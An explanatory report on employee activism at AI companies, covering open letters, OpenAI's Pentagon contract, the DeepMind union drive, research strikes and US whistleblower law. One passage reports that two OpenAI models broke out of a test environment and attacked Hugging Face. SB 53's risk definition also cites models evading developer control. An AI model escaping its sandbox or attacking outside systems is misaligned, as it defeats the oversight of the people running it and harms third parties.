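While Anthropic was holding out, staff at its competitors tried to stop their own employers from taking its place. Their open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

The letter was an attempt to solve a coordination problem. Each company might refuse if it expected the other to refuse, but give in if it expected to refuse alone. The signatories wrote that the Pentagon was exploiting this: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." With a public list of names, executives and staff at both companies would be able to see how many people supported refusing.

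The number of signatures grew quickly:

| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February, evening | Over 160 from Google, over 40 from OpenAI | Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) |
| 27 February | Over 450, of which almost 400 from Google | Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* |
| 28 February | 573 from Google, 93 from OpenAI | Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) |
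| 4 March | 957 in total | 김 (2026), in *“우리는 분열하지 않는다” 구글·오픈AI 직원 957명 집단 반발* |

About half of the early signatories gave their names. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, checked that everyone who signed was a current employee. Most signatories came from Google because it is much larger than OpenAI. OpenAI had an estimated 10,000 employees or fewer, so its 93 signatories were around 1% of its staff, roughly three times Google's share.

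The letter probably came too late to affect OpenAI's decision, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was already negotiating when the signatories asked the company to "continue to refuse". Altman had contacted Michael one day after the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and OpenAI and the Pentagon had a framework within 24 hours, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. On Friday 27 February Altman told staff that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, and that night he announced the deal.

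### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI published part of the contract the next day. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company announced three red lines and argued that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. The contract lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", subject to limits that were narrower than the red lines. On 2 March, OpenAI tightened one of these limits.

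| Subject | OpenAI's red line | Contract as first published | After 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially; a new agreement needed before the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, can use the service |
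| Weapons | No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change announced |
| Automated decisions | No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over of decisions that need human approval under the same authorities | No change announced |

The new surveillance wording addressed the problem Amodei had raised, since it covers data the government can lawfully buy. Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to curb mass surveillance* (Kundu, 2026) quotes the political researcher Tyson Brody, who thought the government could still sweep up Americans' data and call it "incidental collection".

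The weapons clause leaves a larger gap, because it doesn't bar anything when no law or policy requires human control. OpenAI responds that the contract fixes today's laws and policies as the standard, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by rewriting its own rules. OpenAI also relies on other controls. The models run only in the cloud, whereas OpenAI says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. The company also runs its own safety systems, can update them, and has security-cleared engineers involved.

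These controls are stronger than any Google is known to have obtained, and they address the complaint that a supplier can't see what happens on a classified network. But the contract doesn't forbid using the model to pick targets for a person to approve, and running it in the cloud is less of an obstacle to that use.

Outsiders, including most OpenAI staff, can't easily check what the full contract contains. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in a contract amendment that the government had released. A separate document suggested that both sides had agreed to a version of this amendment on 6 February, three weeks before the classified deal. OpenAI said the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the final contract didn't include it. A government lawyer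 first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then, hours later, told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation while the Pentagon looked into it. The Pentagon also denies agreeing to the clause, but neither it nor OpenAI has published the complete signed contract.

### Questions inside OpenAI

Several OpenAI employees criticised the agreement under their own names. The research scientist Aidan McLaughlin wrote on X on 2 March that he didn't think the deal "was worth it", but that he was proud to work somewhere that let people speak their minds. Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety, wanted independent lawyers to analyse the revised wording. Noam Brown, a leading researcher, supported the revision but argued that the public shouldn't have to trust AI companies or intelligence agencies. He wanted democratic decisions before those agencies got access, and said he would become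 more involved in OpenAI's policy work.

OpenAI employees' complaints were partly about procedure. In *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* (Gold, 2026), an anonymous employee said many colleagues accepted the need to support the government but felt that the company had rushed a very important contract. Many respected Anthropic for standing firm, but some were annoyed to see it treated as heroic after its years of work with the Pentagon and Palantir.

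Altman wrote that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and at a staff meeting on 3 March he called rushing it a mistake. But he maintained that OpenAI would have no say over how the military used the models. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told staff, according to Metz, in *OpenAI chief Altman tells staff company has no say over Pentagon decisions*. In a transcript quoted by Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026), he said staff might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, but they didn't "get to weigh in on that". He also argued that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. His argument implies that a company with some limits does more good by taking part than by staying out.

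It's hard to say how much staff influenced the 2 March revision, because OpenAI faced other pressures in the same three days. Altman first wrote the announcement as a message to employees, which suggests that he was worried about their reaction. But customers were also leaving. ChatGPT uninstalls reportedly rose by 295%, and Claude overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. Journalists had also revealed how early Altman had approached the Pentagon.

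### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI on Saturday 7 March, five days after the revision. Early reports called her OpenAI's head of robotics, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026) credited her with leading both robotics and consumer hardware. OpenAI corrected this in a statement added on 9 March to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), saying that she was not a researcher and had been responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division, which Aditya Ramesh led. OpenAI had an interest in making her departure look less important, but its description roughly matches the one in Oreskovic's *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal* (2026), which has her leading hardware and robotics operations teams. She was still a senior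 manager with long experience at Apple and Meta.

Explaining her reasons, she wrote that AI "has an important role in national security" but that surveillance of Americans "without judicial oversight" and lethal autonomy "without human authorization" were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". In a later post she called this "a governance concern first and foremost" and said that such matters were too important for anyone to rush deals or announcements. She described her decision as "about principle, not people" and expressed deep respect for Altman and the team.

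Her complaint was about how OpenAI had made the decision. She did not say that the contract permitted those uses or that she opposed military work. Rewriting a clause afterwards could not resolve her complaint, and the revision also added nothing on weapons.

OpenAI replied that the agreement created "a workable path" for responsible national security uses, with no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons, and promised to keep discussing the issue with employees and others. It has since moved further into defence, hiring Dan Driscoll in November, two months after he resigned as Army Secretary. In *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, Rogelberg (2026) describes the hire as part of a trend.

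### Staff pressure at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the executives' refusal appears to have matched what most outspoken staff wanted, and no petition or resignation against it attracted public attention. Any disagreement known to outsiders came later and concerned a possible settlement. Amodei had said in early March that the company was still having productive talks with the Pentagon about working together within the two limits. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers had complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal.

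Curi gives no names and doesn't explain what the researchers did, so this is weak evidence. The claim is plausible because sought-after researchers have bargaining power, but the Pentagon's position would have been enough to prevent a settlement. Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk on 20 November, the day after its stock market debut.

If Curi is right, staff influenced the terms before the company had agreed to anything, which neither the Google nor the OpenAI protesters managed. These staff also had an easier task, because they needed their executives to keep a public commitment, whereas staff at the other companies needed theirs to give up a deal.

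### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's dispute began earlier and concerned the Israeli military, which used the company's Azure cloud service. The military's use of Microsoft's cloud and AI products grew during the war in Gaza. In 2024, current and former employees formed No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign demanding that Microsoft end its contracts with the Israeli military and government.

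The campaign's methods became more disruptive, and Microsoft dismissed people at each stage. In October 2024 it dismissed two employees who organised a vigil at its headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. In April 2025 Ibtihal Aboussad, a software engineer, lost her job after interrupting a speech by the head of Microsoft's AI division at the company's 50th anniversary celebration. In May another engineer, Joe Lopez, lost his job after interrupting Satya Nadella, the chief executive, at a conference. Microsoft said employees had many ways to raise concerns and should not disrupt its business.

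That same month Microsoft said that reviews, including one by an outside firm, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers. After more than a year of protest, the company had announced no changes to its contracts.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Within days Microsoft commissioned a new review by an outside law firm. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting. Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used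 by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

The reporting was clearly the immediate cause of the withdrawal. Microsoft opened the new review because of it, and Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft said it couldn't obtain without breaching its customers' privacy. The withdrawal also matched the article rather than the protesters' demands, since it affected one unit and the kind of services the journalists had described. Microsoft also continued to punish protest, dismissing four more employees in late August, between the article and the withdrawal, after a protest camp on its campus and a sit-in at Smith's office.

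Some staff still helped to produce the evidence, since the Guardian relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources inside the company, but they did so by talking to journalists, not by protesting. The campaign had also made the subject embarrassing for Microsoft well before August, which may have made it act faster. Nobody can measure that effect, but the protests alone had achieved no visible change in the previous year. In November 2025 Microsoft added a way for staff to use its internal reporting system to raise concerns about how customers use its technology, and the protesters could more plausibly take credit for that change.

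### Comparing the cases

| Company | What staff asked for | How | When in the deal's course | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Refusal of mass domestic surveillance and of killing without human oversight | Open letter with Google staff | The day before the agreement | OpenAI signed for "all lawful purposes", with limits |
| OpenAI | Clearer terms, independent legal advice, more deliberation | Posts on X, a staff meeting, Kalinowski's resignation | In the eight days after | Tighter surveillance wording, before Kalinowski resigned; no announced change on weapons |
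| Anthropic | Not public | Internal pressure, reportedly | During talks about a settlement | No settlement by late November 2026 |
| Microsoft | An end to contracts with the Israeli military and government | Petitions, disruption, a sit-in | Years into the relationship | Some services withdrawn from one unit, after the press investigation |

OpenAI and Microsoft both made concessions on surveillance of civilians, where change was relatively easy. The Pentagon told OpenAI it had no plans for mass domestic surveillance and accepted the new wording within three days. Microsoft kept most of its Israeli business. Neither company announced any concession on weapons.

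The Israeli military also appeared to have broken Microsoft's standard terms, which forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. After the Guardian published its evidence, critics could ask Microsoft to enforce its own terms without having to argue that serving the Israeli military was wrong. If a contract allowed "any lawful use", they could not make that argument against surveillance the law allows.

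## Letters, unions and strikes

Google and OpenAI signed their Pentagon contracts despite staff letters, so a letter with many signatures isn't enough by itself to stop a company. Staff influence depends largely on how much losing the people who object would hurt the company.

### Who has bargaining power

The best machine learning researchers are in very short supply, and companies can't build better models without them. Curi reports that the 2025 competition for talent pushed pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some also get favourable vesting schedules, which make it cheaper to leave, and unusual freedom to say what they think on X. When one of them resigns, the employer often loses them to a competitor. According to Steinhorn, Google DeepMind worries so much about people leaving that it hasn't laid anyone off in years.

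Most staff have much less power. A company can end a contractor's assignment without dismissing anyone, because contractors usually work for an agency or for themselves. Junior employees compete with many applicants for the same job. People on visas tied to their employer could lose their right to stay in the country as well as their income. In the United States, H-1B workers who lose their jobs generally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave. Acting with colleagues matters more for people in these positions, since few of them could win a concession alone.

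The researchers' bargaining power may not last. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before companies could claim that automation had made researchers replaceable too.

### Pressure on OpenAI's politics

The clearest reports of employees influencing a frontier AI company concern OpenAI's political activity. In September 2026 news broke that Greg Brockman, its president, had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees also told Curi that they had helped shift OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

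OpenAI explains the change differently. A spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company's positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own models and how fast they were improving. People close to the companies gave Curi a third explanation, saying that executives had seen the political backlash against AI grow, concluded that some regulation was inevitable, and decided to shape the rules instead of simply fighting them.

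All three explanations could be partly true, and each comes from people with an interest in it. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates. That source had no reason to flatter the researchers, but perhaps had some reason to look for someone to blame. The evidence for staff influence looks stronger for the donation than for the bills, because researchers had criticised that particular group. But Curi doesn't report Brockman's reason for keeping the money.

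These concessions also cost far less than giving up a Pentagon contract would have. Brockman saved $25 million, and OpenAI could endorse a bill without losing a customer.

### Organising a joint letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition to the American government. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control the resulting systems, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

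The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits the careful wording for much of the letter's support. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, which even people who thought it was too early to slow down could support. They used the word "pacing" instead of the more divisive "pause". They also left out the most extreme dangers, so nobody had to endorse a particular view of them.

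The comments some signatories added show how much disagreement this wording allowed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. The wording that made such a broad coalition possible also means that a government could satisfy the request with a research programme, and the signatories might then disagree about whether to use the results.

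The timing helped because the danger was already in the news. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. Timing matters even more when staff want to change a single decision. The April letter against Google's classified contract reached Sundar Pichai on the day the company signed it.

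The petition's website lists signatories with their employers and, in most cases, their jobs. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman didn't sign, although he said in an interview published the same day that the industry might have to slow down. The list later grew to 1,324 names, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

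A junior engineer at Anthropic took little risk by signing the statement, because her chief executive had signed it too. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and the signatories asked nothing of their employers. The statement is therefore good evidence of what AI staff believe about the danger, but weak evidence that they can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

Signing is riskier when a letter is aimed at the signatories' own employer, and many of those who signed the April letter withheld their names. Anonymity protects signatories, but it makes a letter easier to dismiss because readers can't tell whether the unnamed ones are real employees. Organisers can verify each signatory privately, as those behind the February letter from Google and OpenAI staff did. The simplest check is a message to a work address, but the employer may be able to read it. Any other check still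 leaves the organisers with a list of names that could leak.

British unions can show how much support they have without giving the employer names. Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* promised that Google would never receive the signatories' names and that the unions would share them only with official bodies, which would check the level of support in confidence. Organisers of a staff letter could likewise ask a trusted outsider, such as a law firm, to confirm the number of genuine signatures.

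### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

DeepMind staff in Britain began trying to form a union in February 2025, when Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. That date comes from Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. The organisers took some inspiration from Serbia's student protests, which had no single leader. Two organisers spoke to Steinhorn anonymously.

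In early May 2026, DeepMind employees who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98% to seek recognition, meaning Google's acceptance that the union bargains for a group of its workers. The CWU and another union, Unite, then wrote to management. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists what the workers wanted:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the American military
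- the return of the pledge not to make AI for weapons or surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- an individual right to refuse to work on a project on moral grounds

Only people who had already joined the CWU could vote, so the 98% could differ greatly from support across the whole workplace. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize". In November 2026 British staff at the video game company Rockstar Games voted 75.3% to 24.7% against recognising a union, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). The Rockstar campaign concerned pay and working conditions more than ethics, so it's only a rough guide to DeepMind, but it shows that committed organisers can lose a workplace vote by a wide margin.

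On 19 May Google rejected voluntary recognition and offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. In a message to staff, it promised that joining a union would not affect how it treated them, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, a Croatian article based on the Guardian's reporting. Employees told Steinhorn that management had at first tried to discourage them by arguing that unions were undemocratic.

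The talks produced no agreement. The CWU's John Chadfield complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had acted in good faith from the start and had listened to staff who wanted a union and to those who opposed one.

On 12 November the two unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the independent tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that staff expected to vote soon, but gave no date. An earlier attempt by the same unions had not succeeded. The CAC's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records that they had brought a case against Google UK, which still had no recognised union in May 2026.

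A third union, Prospect, has signed a deal that lets it speak to Google employees across Britain, according to Kelly's (2026) *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. Google said it signed to comply with new employment law, which gives unions a right to enter workplaces or contact staff electronically. The deal covers about 7,000 people but leaves out DeepMind, for which the two sides are expected to make a separate arrangement, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Access lets Prospect recruit members but doesn't oblige Google to bargain with it.

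### How a British union wins compulsory recognition

Most recognition in Britain is voluntary, though employers know that a union can apply for an order if they refuse. *Statutory Recognition*, the CAC's guide for applications made since 30 October 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a law firm's guide, together describe the procedure:

1. The union sends the employer a written request that identifies the group of workers it wants to represent, called the bargaining unit. The employer has 10 working days to respond. If it offers to negotiate, both sides have another 20 working days, or longer if they agree.
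2. If there is no agreement, the union applies to the CAC. The employer has five working days to respond and to supply a list of the workers in the unit. An employer that keeps refusing to supply the list risks an order recognising the union.
3. A panel of three decides whether to accept the application. At least 10% of the unit must belong to the union, and no other independent union can already have recognition there.
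4. The panel decides whether the unit is appropriate, if the two sides disagree. It considers in particular whether the unit is compatible with effective management, which stops a union from picking out a few sympathetic teams.
5. If more than half the unit are union members, the CAC can declare the union recognised without a ballot. Otherwise an independent person runs a ballot, and the union wins if most of those who vote support it.

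WIRED's report put the DeepMind unit at about 1,000 people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn put it at 1,200 in London. The unions would therefore need 100 to 120 members to pass the 10% test.

*New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) sets out two changes from April 2026 that made the procedure easier for the unions. They no longer have to show in advance that a majority is likely to support recognition, which was what Unite's petition was for. They also no longer need the votes of at least 40% of the whole unit. If DeepMind's unit has 1,200 workers and 500 of them vote, 251 votes in favour would now be enough, where the old rule required 480. The organisers still want more than half the unit to vote, since a union that won with 251 supporters would be in a weak position to negotiate.

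Google can't weaken the unions' position by hiring more people into the unit, because the CAC measures the unit's size on the day it receives the application, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Once the CAC decides that a ballot is needed, the two sides have 20 working days to agree how the unions can reach the workers. The government's guidance for employers, *Ballot on union recognition*, tells them to let unions meet staff without managers present and not to punish anyone for attending. If the unions lose, they can't apply again for three years.

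### What Google would have to negotiate

If the unions won a ballot, Google would have to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. The law that lets the CAC impose recognition limits collective bargaining to those subjects unless the employer agrees to include more. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported that the unions' own request covered only those three subjects, and that business strategy and corporate governance were understood to be out of scope. Employees told Steinhorn that Google now makes a similar argument.

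None of the workers' demands clearly falls within pay, hours or holidays. Their best prospect is probably the right to refuse certain projects. According to Lewis Silkin, British law lets employers and unions bargain over a wider list of subjects when recognition is voluntary, including the "allocation of work or duties". A right to refuse weapons work would fit that description, so Google could easily agree to include it in a collective agreement. It could also agree to an ethics body or to restrictions on military customers, but the CAC couldn't force it to discuss any of these.

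Even a generous agreement might be hard to enforce. The union can enforce a collective agreement in court only if it is in writing and expressly legally binding, which few are. Some terms can become part of employees' individual contracts, and employees can then sue over them. A right to refuse would be much stronger if Google wrote it into individual contracts.

Recognition would still bring the unions some useful rights. Google would have to give them information they need for bargaining, consult them about large redundancies and negotiate regularly with representatives it can't choose. Those representatives could, for example, accept a smaller pay rise in return for the right to refuse military projects, though colleagues who joined for the pay might not agree to that trade.

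### The Nimbus sit-ins

Staff who go beyond letters and protest inside company offices risk arrest. On 16 April 2024, Google employees in the No Tech for Apartheid campaign held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. In Sunnyvale, they occupied the office of the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people who refused to leave the two offices.

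Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the campaign's count. The company said they had disrupted colleagues' work and broken its rules on conduct. The campaign said Google had also dismissed people who hadn't joined the sit-ins, which Google denied. Employees who occupy an office and refuse to leave can lose American labour law's protection for joint action, whatever their cause.

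The sit-ins didn't end the Nimbus contract, but the dismissals spread news of it. Sofia Liguori, a London engineer at DeepMind, first learned of Nimbus when Google dismissed the American protesters, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She later joined the union campaign, and in February 2026 she helped organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's office, with banners reading "No AI in the kill chain". She kept her job until she resigned in October 2026.

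Staying outside the building may have made a difference, but London staff can't necessarily protest safely. A DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin is suing Google, claiming it unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its work for the Israeli government. Google disputes his claim.

### Research strikes

In May 2026, DeepMind staff in several countries were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to significantly improve core products such as the Gemini assistant but continue their other work. An engineer who helps train Gemini might, for example, stop running experiments meant to make the next version more capable but keep fixing security faults and testing for dangerous behaviour.

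This would put pressure on Google without cutting off existing users, and even a short delay could hurt the company while rivals keep improving their models. It would also suit researchers who object to making AI more powerful but want to keep it safe. Separating safety work from work that makes AI more powerful would be hard, though, because a better way of testing a model can also help its developers improve it.

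A research strike could also be hard to notice. Experiments often fail, so a manager might not be able to tell a striker from a colleague whose work is going badly. That would protect individual strikers, but Google would have little reason to negotiate unless the organisers announced how many people were taking part. London staff couldn't stop the work alone, since Google DeepMind has about a dozen offices across Europe and North America.

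In Britain, a union would have to ballot its members before calling such action, but it would not need to be recognised by the employer. The ballot paper has separate questions for a strike and for action short of one, such as refusing overtime. A research strike would probably count as action short of a strike, which many workers find easier to support. In a November 2026 ballot of BBC journalists, 79% of voters in Great Britain and abroad backed a strike and 91% backed action short of one, according to the Polish article *Dziennikarze BBC poparli strajk w sporze o przymusowe zwolnienia*. After a successful ballot, the union must give the employer 10 days' notice of any action, and its mandate lasts 12 months.

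Someone who refused part of her work without a ballot would be breaking her contract. Even after a lawful ballot, an employer can withhold pay from people who do only part of their job. The law protects staff from dismissal for taking part in industrial action only if the action is lawful, which depends partly on the subject of the dispute. A dispute over whether engineers must accept particular tasks looks safer than one over which customers Google may serve, because a court could treat the second as political.

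After leaving, Liguori decided that petitions had not been enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she told the broadcaster Democracy Now! in October. In December she told Steinhorn that companies could not afford a strike by the people who maintain their models, but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

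## What United States law protects

An engineer who reports a danger alone lacks the numbers that letters and strikes depend on, so she relies on a law that forbids her employer to fire her for it. The United States has no such general law for private companies. Congress has instead protected whistleblowers one industry at a time, starting with fields such as nuclear energy in 1978 and later airlines, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. It has not yet done so for AI, so staff at frontier AI companies rely on state law and on federal laws against defrauding investors. The last row of the table describes the main federal bill.

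| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | Remedy | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger above the catastrophic risk threshold; a breach of the Act's transparency rules | Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, a covered colleague who can investigate | Damages, temporary court orders, legal fees | Contractors; smaller or slower dangers |
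| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees in California | A breach of any law or regulation | Any government agency, a manager, a colleague who can investigate | Damages, a penalty of up to $10,000, legal fees | Contractors; dangers that break no law |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors | Fraud on shareholders; a breach of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress, a manager | Reinstatement, back pay | Dangers that investors know about |
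| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, a possible reward | People who report only inside the company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI; a failure to respond to a serious danger; a security lapse | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Not in force; outside evaluators |

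### SB 53

SB 53 requires only the largest companies to offer the internal reporting channel described earlier, but its ban on retaliation applies to any company above the Act's computing threshold, whatever its revenue. Such a company may not punish a covered employee for a protected disclosure, or make any rule, policy or contract that prevents one. The protection covers the same two subjects as the internal channel, and applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe there is a breach of the Act's transparency rules or a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

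The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly. A danger has to meet all of these conditions:

- **Scale.** The harm would exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as damage.
- **A single incident.** The harm would come from one event.
- **A listed cause.** The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evades the control of its developer or user. It also counts if the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

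LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from a legal research institute, identifies several risks that these conditions exclude. A risk of 49 deaths is too small to qualify. A model that could cause hundreds of deaths at different times and in different ways might not qualify either, because the deaths would not result from a single incident. A cyberattack that a person directs is outside the definition, whatever its size. The Act also excludes risks from information already available elsewhere and from lawful activity of the federal government.

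The definition of a covered employee is unclear. It could include most information security staff, because the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can be a critical safety incident. On a narrow reading, it might include only the few people who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks most employees who do safety-related work probably qualify, but a court may have to decide.

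California's AI safety law doesn't extend its whistleblower protections to contractors, although companies often use them to test models. The governor's expert panel had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes the result of weeks of late bargaining with industry as a high hurdle. Legislators had made other concessions to opponents, such as removing a requirement for independent audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

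The Act's ban on gagging contracts also protects covered employees' right to report breaches of law under section 1102.5, but it doesn't free anyone to criticise the company in public or talk to a journalist. Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by writing to them every year.

A protected report may not lead to any action, because the Attorney General, as LawAI points out, has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. A large company that hides a reportable incident risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the state penalty for retaliating against the employee who reported it is at most $10,000. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the employee reports the office has reviewed, which should give the first official evidence of how much staff use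 the law.

### Section 1102.5

California's general whistleblower law predates SB 53 and protects every employee in the state, including recruiters and accountants. It covers reports of a suspected breach of any state or federal statute, or of any local, state or federal regulation (text on FindLaw). The employee must have reasonable cause to suspect a breach and must report it to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

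SB 53 made this older law much more useful by turning some safety promises into legal duties. A large company now breaks the law if it ignores its own published safety framework, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days (24 hours if people are in imminent danger). Kodama and Chen conclude, as does LawAI, that any California employee can report these breaches, not just covered employees. An engineer who works on a chatbot's interface and finds proof that managers skipped a promised test is therefore protected if she reports it to the Attorney General.

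Several of the law's details suit AI companies well:

- It protects people whose job is to find problems. An employer can't argue that a safety tester was only doing her job when she reported one.
- It applies if the employer merely believes that someone has reported a breach or may do so, which matters when a company is trying to guess who sent an anonymous report.
- It bars employers from punishing an employee for a relative's report. LawAI criticises SB 53 for omitting relatives, because couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. Section 1102.5 fills that gap for reports of lawbreaking, though not for reports of lawful dangers.

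An employee may also refuse to take part in lawbreaking. For example, a manager can't punish an engineer for refusing to delete the records of an incident that the company must report. But the wording on refusals is stricter than the wording on reports, because it covers activity that "would result in a violation" and doesn't mention reasonable cause. An engineer who refuses an instruction because she wrongly thinks it's unlawful therefore takes a greater risk than one who carries it out and reports it. An engineer who refuses to help release a dangerous but lawful model has no protection under this section.

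Another weakness of Section 1102.5 is that it doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. The federal immunity described earlier can protect an employee from a trade secrets lawsuit, but the company could still argue that it dismissed her for taking secret files. SB 53 has no such exception, so the employees it covers are in a stronger position.

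Someone who falls outside both laws may still be able to sue under judge-made law, which generally forbids employers to fire people for reasons that violate a clear public policy. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that even a lawyer often can't predict whether such a claim will succeed. This uncertainty makes the possibility of suing a poor basis for deciding whether to speak out.

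### Fraud on investors, and what changes when a company goes public

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 may protect staff of publicly traded AI companies who report securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of an SEC rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. They can report to a federal agency, to Congress, or to a manager or colleague with authority to investigate. Anyone who suffers retaliation must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. Remedies are meant to make up for what the person lost, and include reinstatement and back pay.

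The coverage of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was disputed for years. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that officials dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. In 2010 Congress extended the Act to subsidiaries and affiliates, which helps American staff of Google DeepMind, a subsidiary of the listed company Alphabet. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act also protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

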